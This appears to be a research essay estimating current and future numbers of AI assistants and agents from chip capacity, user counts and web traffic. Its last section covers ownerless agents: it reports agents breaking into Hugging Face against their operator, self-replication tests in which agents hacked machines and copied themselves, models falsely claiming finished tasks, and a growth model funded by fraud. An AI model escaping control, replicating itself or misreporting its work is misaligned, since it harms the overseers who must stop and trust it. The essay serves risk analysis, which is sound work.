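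In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity of all AI chips sold so far to serve agents grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The finding uses an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, taking account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic capacity.

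That pace probably won't last. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), much of the growth came from replacing one generation of Nvidia chips with the next. A GB300 can run eight times as many agents as an H200 by Li's index, but the following generation will improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. The index also describes what chips could do under good conditions, and when Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

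Nvidia reports that its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt of electricity as its H200 systems. The figure comes from a benchmark by the firm Artificial Analysis that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many a system can handle at an acceptable speed. That count is close to the number required for the population formula, but "up to" means that the 20-fold figure applies to the most favourable conditions.

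Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that computing capacity would probably fall short of demand. For a model of fixed size, it expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that people and companies use was growing about tenfold. It estimated that demand could reach 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or staff at Meta. The Blackwell chips of late 2025 could just about have met the top of that range at 25,000 tokens per request, but not with longer histories.

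There have since been signs of a shortage. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon raised one of its prices for renting an H100 from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, even though a chip first shipped in 2022 would normally be getting cheaper.

Li and Bye worry about the opposite problem, that demand may not keep up with capacity. If the revenues of the leading AI companies keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if just a fifth of the new capacity served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Demand will have to grow even faster, or prices will fall, or many agents will have no work.

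Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that AI was getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology had, with prices dropping thirteenfold a year. Stewart specifies that this means the price of a given level of performance. That price can fall sharply while the rent on a chip goes up, because a small new model can now do what only a large one could do a year ago. Falling prices also help reconcile the two Epoch AI articles. If customers use ten times as many tokens and pay half as much for each, revenue grows fivefold.

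### Testing the forecasts

The published forecasts can be roughly tested by assuming that each agent writes 1 million tokens a day. On the METR tasks, an efficient agent can do about one human working day's work with that many tokens. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's employees also averaged about 1 million output tokens each per day, based on a report that 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month.

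The table compares the total with OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025 and with the output of all GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of that year, assuming requests of 25,000 tokens. Those chips could have generated about 520 trillion tokens a day.

| Forecast | Tokens written per day | Multiple of OpenAI's output | Multiple of the chips' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 1 billion agents in 2029 | 1 quadrillion | 53 | 2 |
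| An assistant for each of 8 billion people | 8 quadrillion | 420 | 15 |
| Gartner, 10 billion agents in 2030 | 10 quadrillion | 530 | 19 |
| Huawei, 900 billion agents in 2035 | 900 quadrillion | 47,000 | 1,700 |

The comparison with OpenAI looks alarming mainly because OpenAI has a small share of the world's chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January at 15 million, and OpenAI's 480,000 for inference are about 3% of that. Epoch AI also finds that the leading laboratories do not use a large part of the world's AI computing capacity. Scaling OpenAI's output up to all the world's chips reduces the shortfall for 8 billion assistants from 420 times to about 13 times, close to the 15 times in the last column.

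A 15-fold shortfall isn't very large for an industry whose capacity more than triples each year. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, the chips could support 8 billion busy assistants by early 2028 and 900 billion busy agents by early 2032, as long as the chips were used for nothing else. Well before the target years of IDC's and Gartner's forecasts, there would be enough capacity for the numbers of agents they predict.

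But Huawei's forecast requires six years of such growth, which comes partly from rising investment. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five American technology companies spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, and that analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. If spending kept doubling each year, it would reach $32 trillion in 2032, roughly the size of the US economy today. If capacity instead only doubled each year, there would not be enough for the 8 billion assistants until late 2029, and at the end of 2035 there would be enough for about 60% of Huawei's agents.

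### Idle agents, small models and falling prices

The result of this test depends mostly on the assumption of 1 million tokens a day, which is far too high for most people's assistants. An assistant that writes five replies a day, each as long as the average ChatGPT message in the OpenAI estimate, uses only 20,000 tokens. The figures below are again multiples of what the GB200 and GB300 chips could generate at the end of 2025.

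| Tokens each agent writes per day | 8 billion assistants | 900 billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15 | 1,700 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.7 |

So the chips that existed at the end of 2025 could already have given everyone on Earth a lightly used assistant. Even Huawei's total becomes feasible within a year or so if most of its agents are phone features that write a page or two of text a day. If the agents are meant to be digital workers, running them would take more than a thousand times the capacity of the 2025 chips.

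Idle agents still need storage for their history. A cache for 8,000 tokens of Kimi K2.6 takes about 280 megabytes, so caches for 900 billion agents would need more than 300 times the fast memory of all those chips. But the system can save an idle agent's history as ordinary text, which takes a few tens of kilobytes, and rebuild the cache when the agent wakes. Each rebuild takes some computing, so an agent that wakes every minute to check an inbox uses much more computing than one that wakes only when its user calls.

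The estimate also depends on whether the million tokens include text that the agent reads. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, came from cached text they had already processed. If the million includes such text and an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, it writes only about 38,000 tokens a day. In that case, 8 billion assistants would have needed about 60% of the chips' capacity rather than 15 times their full capacity.

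For the same reason, a large volume of tokens doesn't necessarily mean a large number of agents. *Industrialising Intelligence* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a figure from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of OpenRouter, that agents on OpenRouter use 130.9 trillion tokens a week, or about 19 trillion a day. If each agent read and wrote a total of 1 million tokens a day, that would be 19 million agents, but if each wrote 1 million and read 25 million, it would be about 720,000.

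The same chips can run many more agents if the agents use smaller models. In Li and Bye's estimate, switching from the most capable models to DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the number of agents by between 11 and 57. The test already includes some of that gain because it uses Kimi K2.6, which is fairly cheap. Its maker charges $4 per million output tokens, less than a seventh of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If every assistant ran on a model as large as GPT-5.5, they would probably need several times more capacity than the tables show.

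Falling prices affect how many agents people can afford more directly than how many the available chips can run. In 2025, GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, so 8 billion agents each writing a million tokens a day would have cost $29 trillion a year. If the price fell thirteenfold, the bill would be $2.2 trillion, and if it fell thirteenfold again, about $170 billion. Multiplying this fall in price by the growth in computing capacity would count some of the gains from better chips twice, since they contribute to both.

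Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of tokens a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. The top 10% of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Epoch AI estimated that $300 a day buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If OpenAI's models cost about the same, the median researcher was using about 40 million tokens a day, the same as 2,000 people with lightly used assistants.

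A few million people working like that could use up the capacity that would otherwise run billions of assistants. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage the largest models will go to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Companies could then run fewer agents than the public and still use most of the computing power.

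## How many assistants and agents are in use now

Nobody keeps a worldwide register of AI agents. Companies do publish how many people use their AI assistants, and the largest of these totals now exceed a billion. Most of these users only chat, but the totals show how many people a company could quickly reach by adding an agent to an app they already have. OpenAI has begun to do this.

### Users of AI assistants

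More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which covers OpenAI's December 2 briefing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference, gives the same number but doesn't state the period it covers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* specifies that this is a monthly figure and adds that Meta reported over a billion monthly users for Meta AI in autumn 2025.

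The largest Chinese assistant is Doubao, from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, according to figures from the Beijing analytics firm QuestMobile reported in IT之家's *報告称红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). HK01's *內地AI原生APP用戶量排行* (2026) gives QuestMobile's June figures for Doubao's rivals, including Alibaba's Qwen.

| Assistant | Users | Period | Date | Who counted |
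|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | Week | December 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini | 1 billion | Month | October 2026 | Google |
| Meta AI | Over 1 billion | Month | Autumn 2025 | Meta |
| Doubao | 419 million | Month | September 2026 | QuestMobile |
| Qwen | 167 million | Month | June 2026 | QuestMobile |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | Month | June 2026 | QuestMobile |

These totals add up to 3.9 billion, equal to nearly half the world's population, but the number of people is much lower because anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice.

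The Chinese figures give a rough idea of the overlap. In June, Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek had a combined total of 679 million users. But CIW's *China’s AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* (2026) points out that all the apps in QuestMobile's category together reached only 499 million different people. So at least 180 million of the 679 million were repeat counts, and the average user of the three apps used at least 1.36 of them.

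The totals also cover different periods, some a week and others a month. Someone who opens an assistant once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four, so ChatGPT's monthly total must be higher than its weekly total of 1.2 billion.

Roughly 1.75 billion to 2.9 billion people use AI assistants, or between 21% and 35% of the 8.3 billion people alive. The three American companies don't offer their assistants in mainland China, so their users hardly overlap with the 546 million people who used Chinese AI apps in September. The low end of the range applies if everyone who uses Gemini or Meta AI also uses ChatGPT, and the high end applies if the American assistants' users overlap only as much as those of the three Chinese ones. Neither end is a strict limit, because some people have two accounts with the same company, and the range leaves out smaller assistants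 such as Perplexity, which had over 100 million monthly users in April.

Outside trackers' user counts sometimes differ greatly from the companies' own. etnet's *豆包、千問成全球第二、三大AI應用，千問月活躍用戶數飆552%* (2026) reports a Chinese ranking that put Gemini at 115 million monthly users in February 2026. Gemini's audience can hardly have grown almost ninefold by the autumn, so most of the gap probably comes from what each side counts as using Gemini. The same ranking put ChatGPT at 956 million monthly users, close to OpenAI's figure of over 900 million weekly users at the time.

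Trackers disagree about Doubao too. In *AI App半年考*, 杜 and 罗 (2026) counted 528 million monthly users in June across its website and app, while QuestMobile counted 382 million on the app alone. 杜 and 罗 also show how much a promotion can inflate a monthly total. Qwen rose from 72 million users in January to 322 million in February, when Alibaba was spending heavily on Lunar New Year giveaways, then fell to between 170 million and 190 million.

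### From chatting to delegating

Most people use these assistants lightly. Doubao's users opened the app 72 times in September and spent 132.5 minutes in it, or about four and a half minutes a day in visits of less than two minutes each. In the United States, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found in March 2026 that half of adults had used AI in the past week. Nearly half of those users had used it only a few times, according to Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026), and most had completed just one or two tasks with it on their busiest day.

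The number of users and the total amount of use can also move in opposite directions. Over the year to June, DeepSeek lost 20% of its users, but the time each remaining user spent on it more than doubled, so total time on the app rose by about two-thirds.

At work, people mostly ask AI for information and text. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) lists searching for information or technical help as the most common use, at 37%, followed by writing and generating ideas, at 32% each, and administrative tasks, at 27%. Fewer workers used AI for customer support or managing supplies, where an agent would be most likely to act on its own.

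The best survey evidence on delegation comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). In July, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults about ten kinds of office work, such as analysing data and keeping records. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. About 160 million people are employed in the United States, so one in five is roughly 32 million workers.

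But these workers don't necessarily have agents. A lawyer who now pastes contracts into ChatGPT for summarising, instead of sending them to a junior colleague, has delegated a task to AI without using an agent. The question also misses people who do have agents. A worker whose assistant rebooks flights that the worker used to rebook personally would answer no, because no colleague or contractor has lost the task.

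Other answers in the survey suggest that AI is still mostly a helper. Among people who design computer systems or software, 10% said AI did most or all of that work, and the share was below 7% for every other task. Workers used two-thirds of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including only 6% with no changes. An agent that sends emails or makes purchases before anyone can correct its mistakes would have to be right more often than that.

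Agents that clearly qualify as personal assistants are much newer. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that are always on and can act without a prompt. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud for browsing the web. It remembers how its user likes to work and can watch the user's email and calendar for changes. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and, once the user approves, asks for a refund.

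OpenAI has not said how many dots people use. In December it opened them to everyone on the $20-a-month Plus plan, and Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that OpenAI gave no date for free accounts. ChatGPT has just over 100 million paid personal and staff accounts, about 8% of its weekly users. The number of people who can have a dot may be somewhat lower, because OpenAI's list of eligible plans does not include Go, its cheaper subscription. The number who use one is probably much lower still. OpenAI switches dots on by default for large companies, so a published count of active dots might include many that nobody has given a task.

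Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on September 8. By Meta's count, over 10 million people had set up accounts within about seven weeks, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That is under 3% of the two countries' population. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* adds that about a quarter of users, or about 2.5 million people, use Muse every day. Shopping is the most common use, and more than a quarter of users average purchases of over $200, so many of them are letting an agent act for them.

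Even if every paying ChatGPT customer had a dot, dots and Muse together would reach about 110 million people, or 1.3% of humanity. Other companies' agents would add to that, but coding agents, the best established kind, had far fewer users than chatbots early in 2026. OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT at that time and just over 2 million for its coding agent Codex, or about one Codex user for every 450 ChatGPT users.

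### Who is missing, and how far assistants could spread

The largest group without an assistant is the roughly two billion people who don't use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, estimated in late 2025 that about 6 billion people, nearly three-quarters of humanity, were online. More than nine in ten people in rich countries were online, compared with only about a quarter in the poorest countries.

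Agents are less evenly spread than chatbots. A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, more than a fifth of average yearly income in a country the World Bank classes as low-income. Muse is free for most users, but Meta offers it in only two countries so far, both rich. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Zuckerberg said expansion would take time because Muse needs so much computing. He aims to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year, and Meta is building capacity for over a billion users in the next few years.

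OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes the users of the company's individual plans as increasingly global and diverse.

Older people may also be slow to adopt agents, though the history of phones suggests this won't last. QuestMobile found that people over 46 now make up more than 40% of China's mobile internet users, and their share is still growing. China's mobile internet shows roughly where adoption levels off. It had 1.281 billion monthly users in September 2026, about nine-tenths of the population, and grew by only 0.9% in a year. AI apps had reached 43% of those users.

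A plausible long-run ceiling for a cheap technology that runs on a phone is about nine in ten people. Reaching that worldwide could take decades, since the number of people online took about twenty years to grow from one billion to six billion. Assistants can spread faster than the internet did because the phones and networks they need already exist, but they can't spread much beyond the people who are online.

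IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the totals OpenAI has published for ChatGPT since 2023. Weekly users doubled from 200 million to 400 million in the six months to February 2025, but doubling from 500 million to a billion took about seventeen months. Between October 2025 and October 2026, weekly users grew by half, from 800 million to 1.2 billion. At that rate, ChatGPT would have 6 billion weekly users in late 2030, as many people as were online in 2025. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, because the people who don't yet use ChatGPT are harder to reach and many already use a rival.

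*Virtual Agent Economies* claims only that large fractions of humanity could have an assistant. This looks reasonable, because between a fifth and a third of humanity already uses an app to which a company could add one. The main obstacle is the cost of running agents for people who don't pay. Facebook could serve billions of people free because each one cost very little. Muse costs more to run, so Meta plans to start earning money from it "somewhat sooner" than from its earlier products.

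### Agents that organisations run

Most of the evidence on organisations is about the share of companies that use AI or agents. The consultancy McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms of all sizes whether they use AI, and the share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, with the question unchanged. That share includes firms that make any use of AI, such as a shop owner who asks a chatbot to write a sign.

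Both surveys show that organisations are adopting the technology, but neither can be used to calculate the number of agents, because a bank with 50,000 agents and a manufacturer with three each count as one company. OpenAI's claim to reach more than two million businesses, which CTV News reported, has the same limitation. So does Meta's figure of over a million businesses using its customer-service agents each week, although each of those businesses has at least one agent.

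In September 2026 Anthropic reported a direct count of about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. This figure is useful for comparing populations because it has a clear unit and leaves out idle agents. If each agent were active a fifth of the time, there would be about 150,000 in total, the number Gartner expects the average giant company to have in use by 2028. But Anthropic is far from typical, because it makes the models its agents run on and employs a great many programmers.

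Token use gives a rougher estimate of the total. Around the time ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users, OpenAI was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect their own software to its models. That is about 22 trillion a day, slightly more than agents use on OpenRouter, so the same assumptions about how much each agent reads and writes give a similar range of about 830,000 to 22 million agents. The number of agents behind this traffic must be lower, because OpenAI's customers also run ordinary chatbots and translation tools, but OpenAI is only one of several suppliers.

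Personal assistants also use some of the tokens. OpenClaw, a free agent that people usually run on their own computers, works by calling models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb*. OpenAI would see a developer's account and a stream of requests, whether the agent was answering a shop's customers or sorting one person's email.

### Measuring agents by web traffic

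Axios also writes that bots' share of web traffic grew rapidly in 2025, but gives no figure. A bot is any program that requests web pages automatically, and most kinds are much older than AI agents. Search engines send bots to index pages, shops use them to check rivals' prices, and AI companies use them to collect text for training. A rise in bot traffic could come from any of these.

Website operators and the network companies that serve them have several ways to identify agents. Each page request includes a line of text called the user-agent header, which names the program making the request. Ordinary browsers send this header too, and the word "agent" in its name does not refer to AI. A company that wants websites to recognise its agent can give it a distinctive name and publish the internet addresses it uses. It can also have the agent sign each request with a cryptographic key, which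 is harder to fake than a name.

These methods find only agents whose makers cooperate. To find the others, operators look for behaviour that is unusual in people, such as filling in a long form in half a second or opening pages at perfectly regular intervals. They can also check whether a request comes from a data centre or a home. An agent that controls a normal browser at a moderate pace is hard to tell from a person, especially if it has signed in with its user's password, as a dot can. Checking the location can still help with a dot, because its cloud computer is in a data centre, but not with OpenClaw on a home computer, which uses the same internet address as its owner.

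Once an operator knows which requests come from agents, the number of agents still depends on how many requests each one makes:

number of agents = requests from agents ÷ requests per agent

Suppose a travel site receives 10 million requests a day and 20% of them come from agents. Those 2 million requests could come from 200,000 agents that each look up one hotel and make 10 requests, or from 200 agents that each compare every hotel in Europe and make 10,000. The share of traffic is 20% either way. The number of agent requests could also double without any new agents, if each agent checked twice as many hotels before booking.

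Other agents would not appear in the site's logs. OpenAI offers more than 10,000 plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services. A dot that books a table through one of them may never load the restaurant's web page. An agent that checks invoices inside a company's network may never use the public web.

A request also doesn't show whose agent made it. A dot comparing hotel prices for a family looks much like an agent comparing them for a rival hotel, particularly if both run in the same company's data centres. Traffic can show that agents are becoming more active, which matters to people who run websites, but we can't use it to separate personal assistants from independent agents.

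### Whether independent agents are already ahead

Predictions that agents will soon outnumber people online are common, but they rarely include a current count. Andile Ngcaba, chair of the investment firm Convergence Partners, expects agents to overtake humans on the internet before 2030 (ITWeb, 2026). The investor Rohit Krishnan thinks that eight billion people using agents "in any meaningful sense" would soon produce a trillion agents (Axios).

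Personal assistants have the most accounts among the agents that companies have counted. Muse alone has over 10 million users, while a million or more businesses use Meta's customer-service agents. IDC's forecast implies a larger number of business agents, about 25 million in 2025, but that is an estimate and may include agents that each serve one employee. If chatbots counted as assistants, assistants would be far ahead, because about two billion people use chatbots.

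The numbers of assistants and agents are much closer if we count instances running at once. Doubao's 419 million users have it open for about 0.3% of the month on average, so about 1.3 million people have it open at any moment. Anthropic had 30,000 agents running on one platform, and 43 companies running that many each would match Doubao. If all the world's chatbot users spent as long with their assistants as Doubao's do, between 5 million and 9 million would have one open at any moment, and 300 such companies would match the higher figure. An assistant's model is also idle for much of the time its user spends reading and typing, whereas an agent can keep working all night.

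Nobody has published how many companies run agents on a scale close to Anthropic's, and 300 may be far too many to expect today. Independent agents could still outnumber personal assistants if sub-agents are counted. Axios describes Gas Town, a system in which one programmer directs dozens of coding agents that monitor one another's work. This setup would add one to a count of users but dozens to a count of instances, though only some definitions would class those agents as independent.

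Dots make the division harder still, because OpenAI sells the same agent as a personal assistant and as a "teammate" for a whole organisation. A dot that prepares an executive for meetings and also updates the company's list of software faults would belong to both groups. Even if OpenAI published the number of dots, the total would not show how many were personal assistants.

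## Agents with no human principal

A dot that works for both an executive and a company still has somebody who can switch it off, but some independent agents might not. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel in September described loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. This can be temporary. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 acted against the intentions of their operator, OpenAI, for about two and a half days. OpenAI later contained them, but an agent with no principal has no operator to do that.

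### How an agent comes to answer to nobody

The most ordinary cause is neglect. Suppose an employee sets up an agent to chase unpaid invoices, gives it a password and a payment card, and then leaves the company. If nobody cancels the password or the card, the agent keeps writing to customers. The company could still stop the agent, so it formally has a principal, but nobody there remembers it exists.

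Well-documented cases are hard to find, partly because the people who could report an abandoned agent have forgotten about it. Most such agents probably don't last long, because the card that pays for them expires or the AI company retires the model they depend on. They also have no particular reason to multiply.

A person can also set up an agent to support itself. The agent would earn money, keep it in a cryptocurrency wallet, which needs no bank account, and spend it on inference. If *The Agent Economy* is right that today's agents all still depend on a human, no agent fully supports itself yet. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, came fairly close in 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, still supervised it.

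The agent markets proposed in *Virtual Agent Economies* could make self-funding easier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might be able to exchange agent currencies for ordinary money and use it to secure computing capacity. An agent that could make this exchange without a human could buy its own running time. Tomašev and colleagues want these exchanges regulated, possibly with some human oversight.

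Third, an agent could copy itself onto other computers without permission. If the copy consists only of scaffolding and still calls a company's model over the internet, that company can cut it off. Nobody can cut off a copy this way if it includes the model's weights (its parameters).

There is no confirmed case of a language model spreading like this outside a test. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had done it in the wild, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. In October, Anthropic still described it as a future possibility. The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do, as Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*.

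Ordinary malware shows how long ownerless software can survive. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Its makers seem to have abandoned it fairly early, but it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later.

### When a population of such agents would grow

A population of ownerless agents persists only if the agents replace themselves at least as fast as people shut them down. Suppose each copy earns *e* dollars a day and costs *h* dollars a day to run. Starting a new copy costs *k* dollars, and people shut down a share *s* of the copies each day. If the agents spend all their surplus on new copies, then:

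daily growth = (e − h) ÷ k − s

With the invented values e = $12, h = $10 and k = $100, each copy has $2 a day left over. That pays for a fiftieth of a new copy, so the population grows by 2% a day before any shutdowns. It shrinks by 1% a day if people shut down 3% of the copies each day, but grows by 1% a day, doubling in about 70 days, if they shut down only 1%.

The break-even point is a shutdown rate of 2% a day. At that rate the average copy survives for 50 days and saves $100, the price of its replacement. Defenders can therefore shrink the population without catching every copy, as long as they catch the average copy before it has paid for another.

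Small changes in earnings or running costs can greatly affect growth, which depends on the difference between them. If earnings in the example fell from $12 to $10, there would be no surplus, and any shutdown rate above zero would eventually eliminate the population. If running costs halved to $5 and earnings stayed the same, the population would grow by 4% a day even with 3% of copies shut down each day, and would double in less than three weeks.

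But earnings would probably fall as inference got cheaper, because companies' own agents would get cheaper too and competition would lower the price of the work. An ownerless agent selling honest work would be at a disadvantage, since it can't sign an enforceable contract and many customers would want to know who they were paying. It wouldn't have to make a profit for an owner, though.

Agents that commit crimes could raise their earnings through fraud, and could bring both *h* and *k* close to zero by using stolen computing power. Their population then grows if they take over new machines faster than people clean up or disconnect the old ones. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports a similar condition from Anthropic, which said that even a slow network could keep growing if each compromised device infected enough others.

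The formula is better at showing whether a population would start to grow than how large it would get. A larger population attracts more attention, which raises *s*. It also uses up the easiest customers, victims or unprotected machines, so each new copy tends to earn less or spread more slowly than earlier ones.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well models perform the separate tasks they would need to do to copy themselves. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 20 evaluations covering four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing capacity, running a copy on a new computer, and keeping that copy running outside human control.

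The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing capacity, and worse at running copies and maintaining access to the computers. In an earlier round, every model failed a test based on banks' identity checks on new customers.

AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models were then unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and the tests used simplified versions of each step. Even a fairly high score on separate steps can mean a low chance of completing them all. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

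The scores may also sometimes understate what the models can do. Some models refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, and others claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything.

AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure, but two other organisations tested the whole sequence in 2026. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, instructed agents to break into test computers and start working copies of themselves there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, the open model Qwen 3.6 spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, averaging about 50 minutes per successful jump.

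Palisade's 81% comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which set up copies of Qwen because it had no access to its own weights and so couldn't copy itself. The test computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which computers to attack and what to do there. The result is therefore evidence about ability, but very weak evidence about whether an agent would try this without instructions. O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results would look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring.

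Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman then asked, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), whether self-copying agents would need powerful computers. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters ran inference on eight of the nine types of hardware.

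TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* adds that Anthropic ran a model with about 25 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing around $55 each. The boxes cost about $825 in total, far less than one AI chip. This weakens the old objection that a rogue agent would struggle to find enough computing power.

Some press accounts made Anthropic's forecast sound firmer than it was. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Zhou and Freeman predicted only that small models would by then match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified tests, and thought that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

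Security experts disagreed about how worrying this was. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more concerned because a worm that improvises and needs no central service could be difficult to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was worth considering but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

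The size of the models helps defenders. O'Reilly pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. Anthropic's smaller models need less, but TechRadar reports that each copy would still require sending several gigabytes, and that spreading faster would make a worm easier to detect. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to take days to double in number. If it took five days, the population would grow by about 15% a day, and people would have to remove roughly that share of the copies every day to stop the growth.

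### How many there could be

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR imagined agents that obtained model weights, earned money, bought computing capacity and avoided shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to such agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. METR also said that it was not prioritizing this particular threat.

At the invented running cost of $10 a day per copy, 10,000 copies would cost $36.5 million a year, which a large fraud operation might be able to pay. A million would cost $3.65 billion, more than the $2.9 billion in business email fraud losses reported to the FBI for 2023. If running costs fell thirteenfold, as the price of a given level of AI performance recently did in a year, the million copies would cost about $280 million a year.

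One objection to METR's analysis was that chip makers and cloud companies would vet their customers more carefully once rogue agents appeared, so the agents' share of computing capacity would shrink. But many firms rent out small servers, and checking every customer would be difficult. Critics could also argue that criminals would do more damage with agents they control than ownerless agents would do. That seems plausible for the near future, but it is an argument about harm, not about how many agents there would be, and both kinds could exist at the same time.

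The later tests have strengthened METR's case about ability. Models have become much better at copying themselves in easy environments and can run on cheaper hardware than many sceptics expected. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. Nobody has yet shown that ownerless agents can earn more than they cost for months at a time, or survive a serious effort to remove them, and a population of millions would need to do at least one of these.

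The largest number from the recent experiments came from Palisade's public simulator, which produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or one doubling about every 53 minutes. That number is much less informative than it looks because the simulator assumed an unlimited supply of targets as easy as those in the test. The Decoder reports that the researchers called the result an upper limit.

Cheap devices wouldn't support an enormous number of agents either. If each copy needed 15 TV boxes, a worm that took over a million boxes would run about 67,000 copies. These would be slow, since The Korea Times reports that parts of the replication process could take days on such hardware. By comparison, Li and Bye's lowest estimate for the most capable models was 33 million agents on the chips made from 2025 to 2027. So ownerless agents could be a serious security problem and still be a tiny share of all agents.

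According to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, Anthropic predicted "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", including some outside human control, and said that this prediction went beyond its experiments. The prediction supports the idea that some independent agents will have no principal, but it gives no reason to think that these will make independent agents outnumber assistants.

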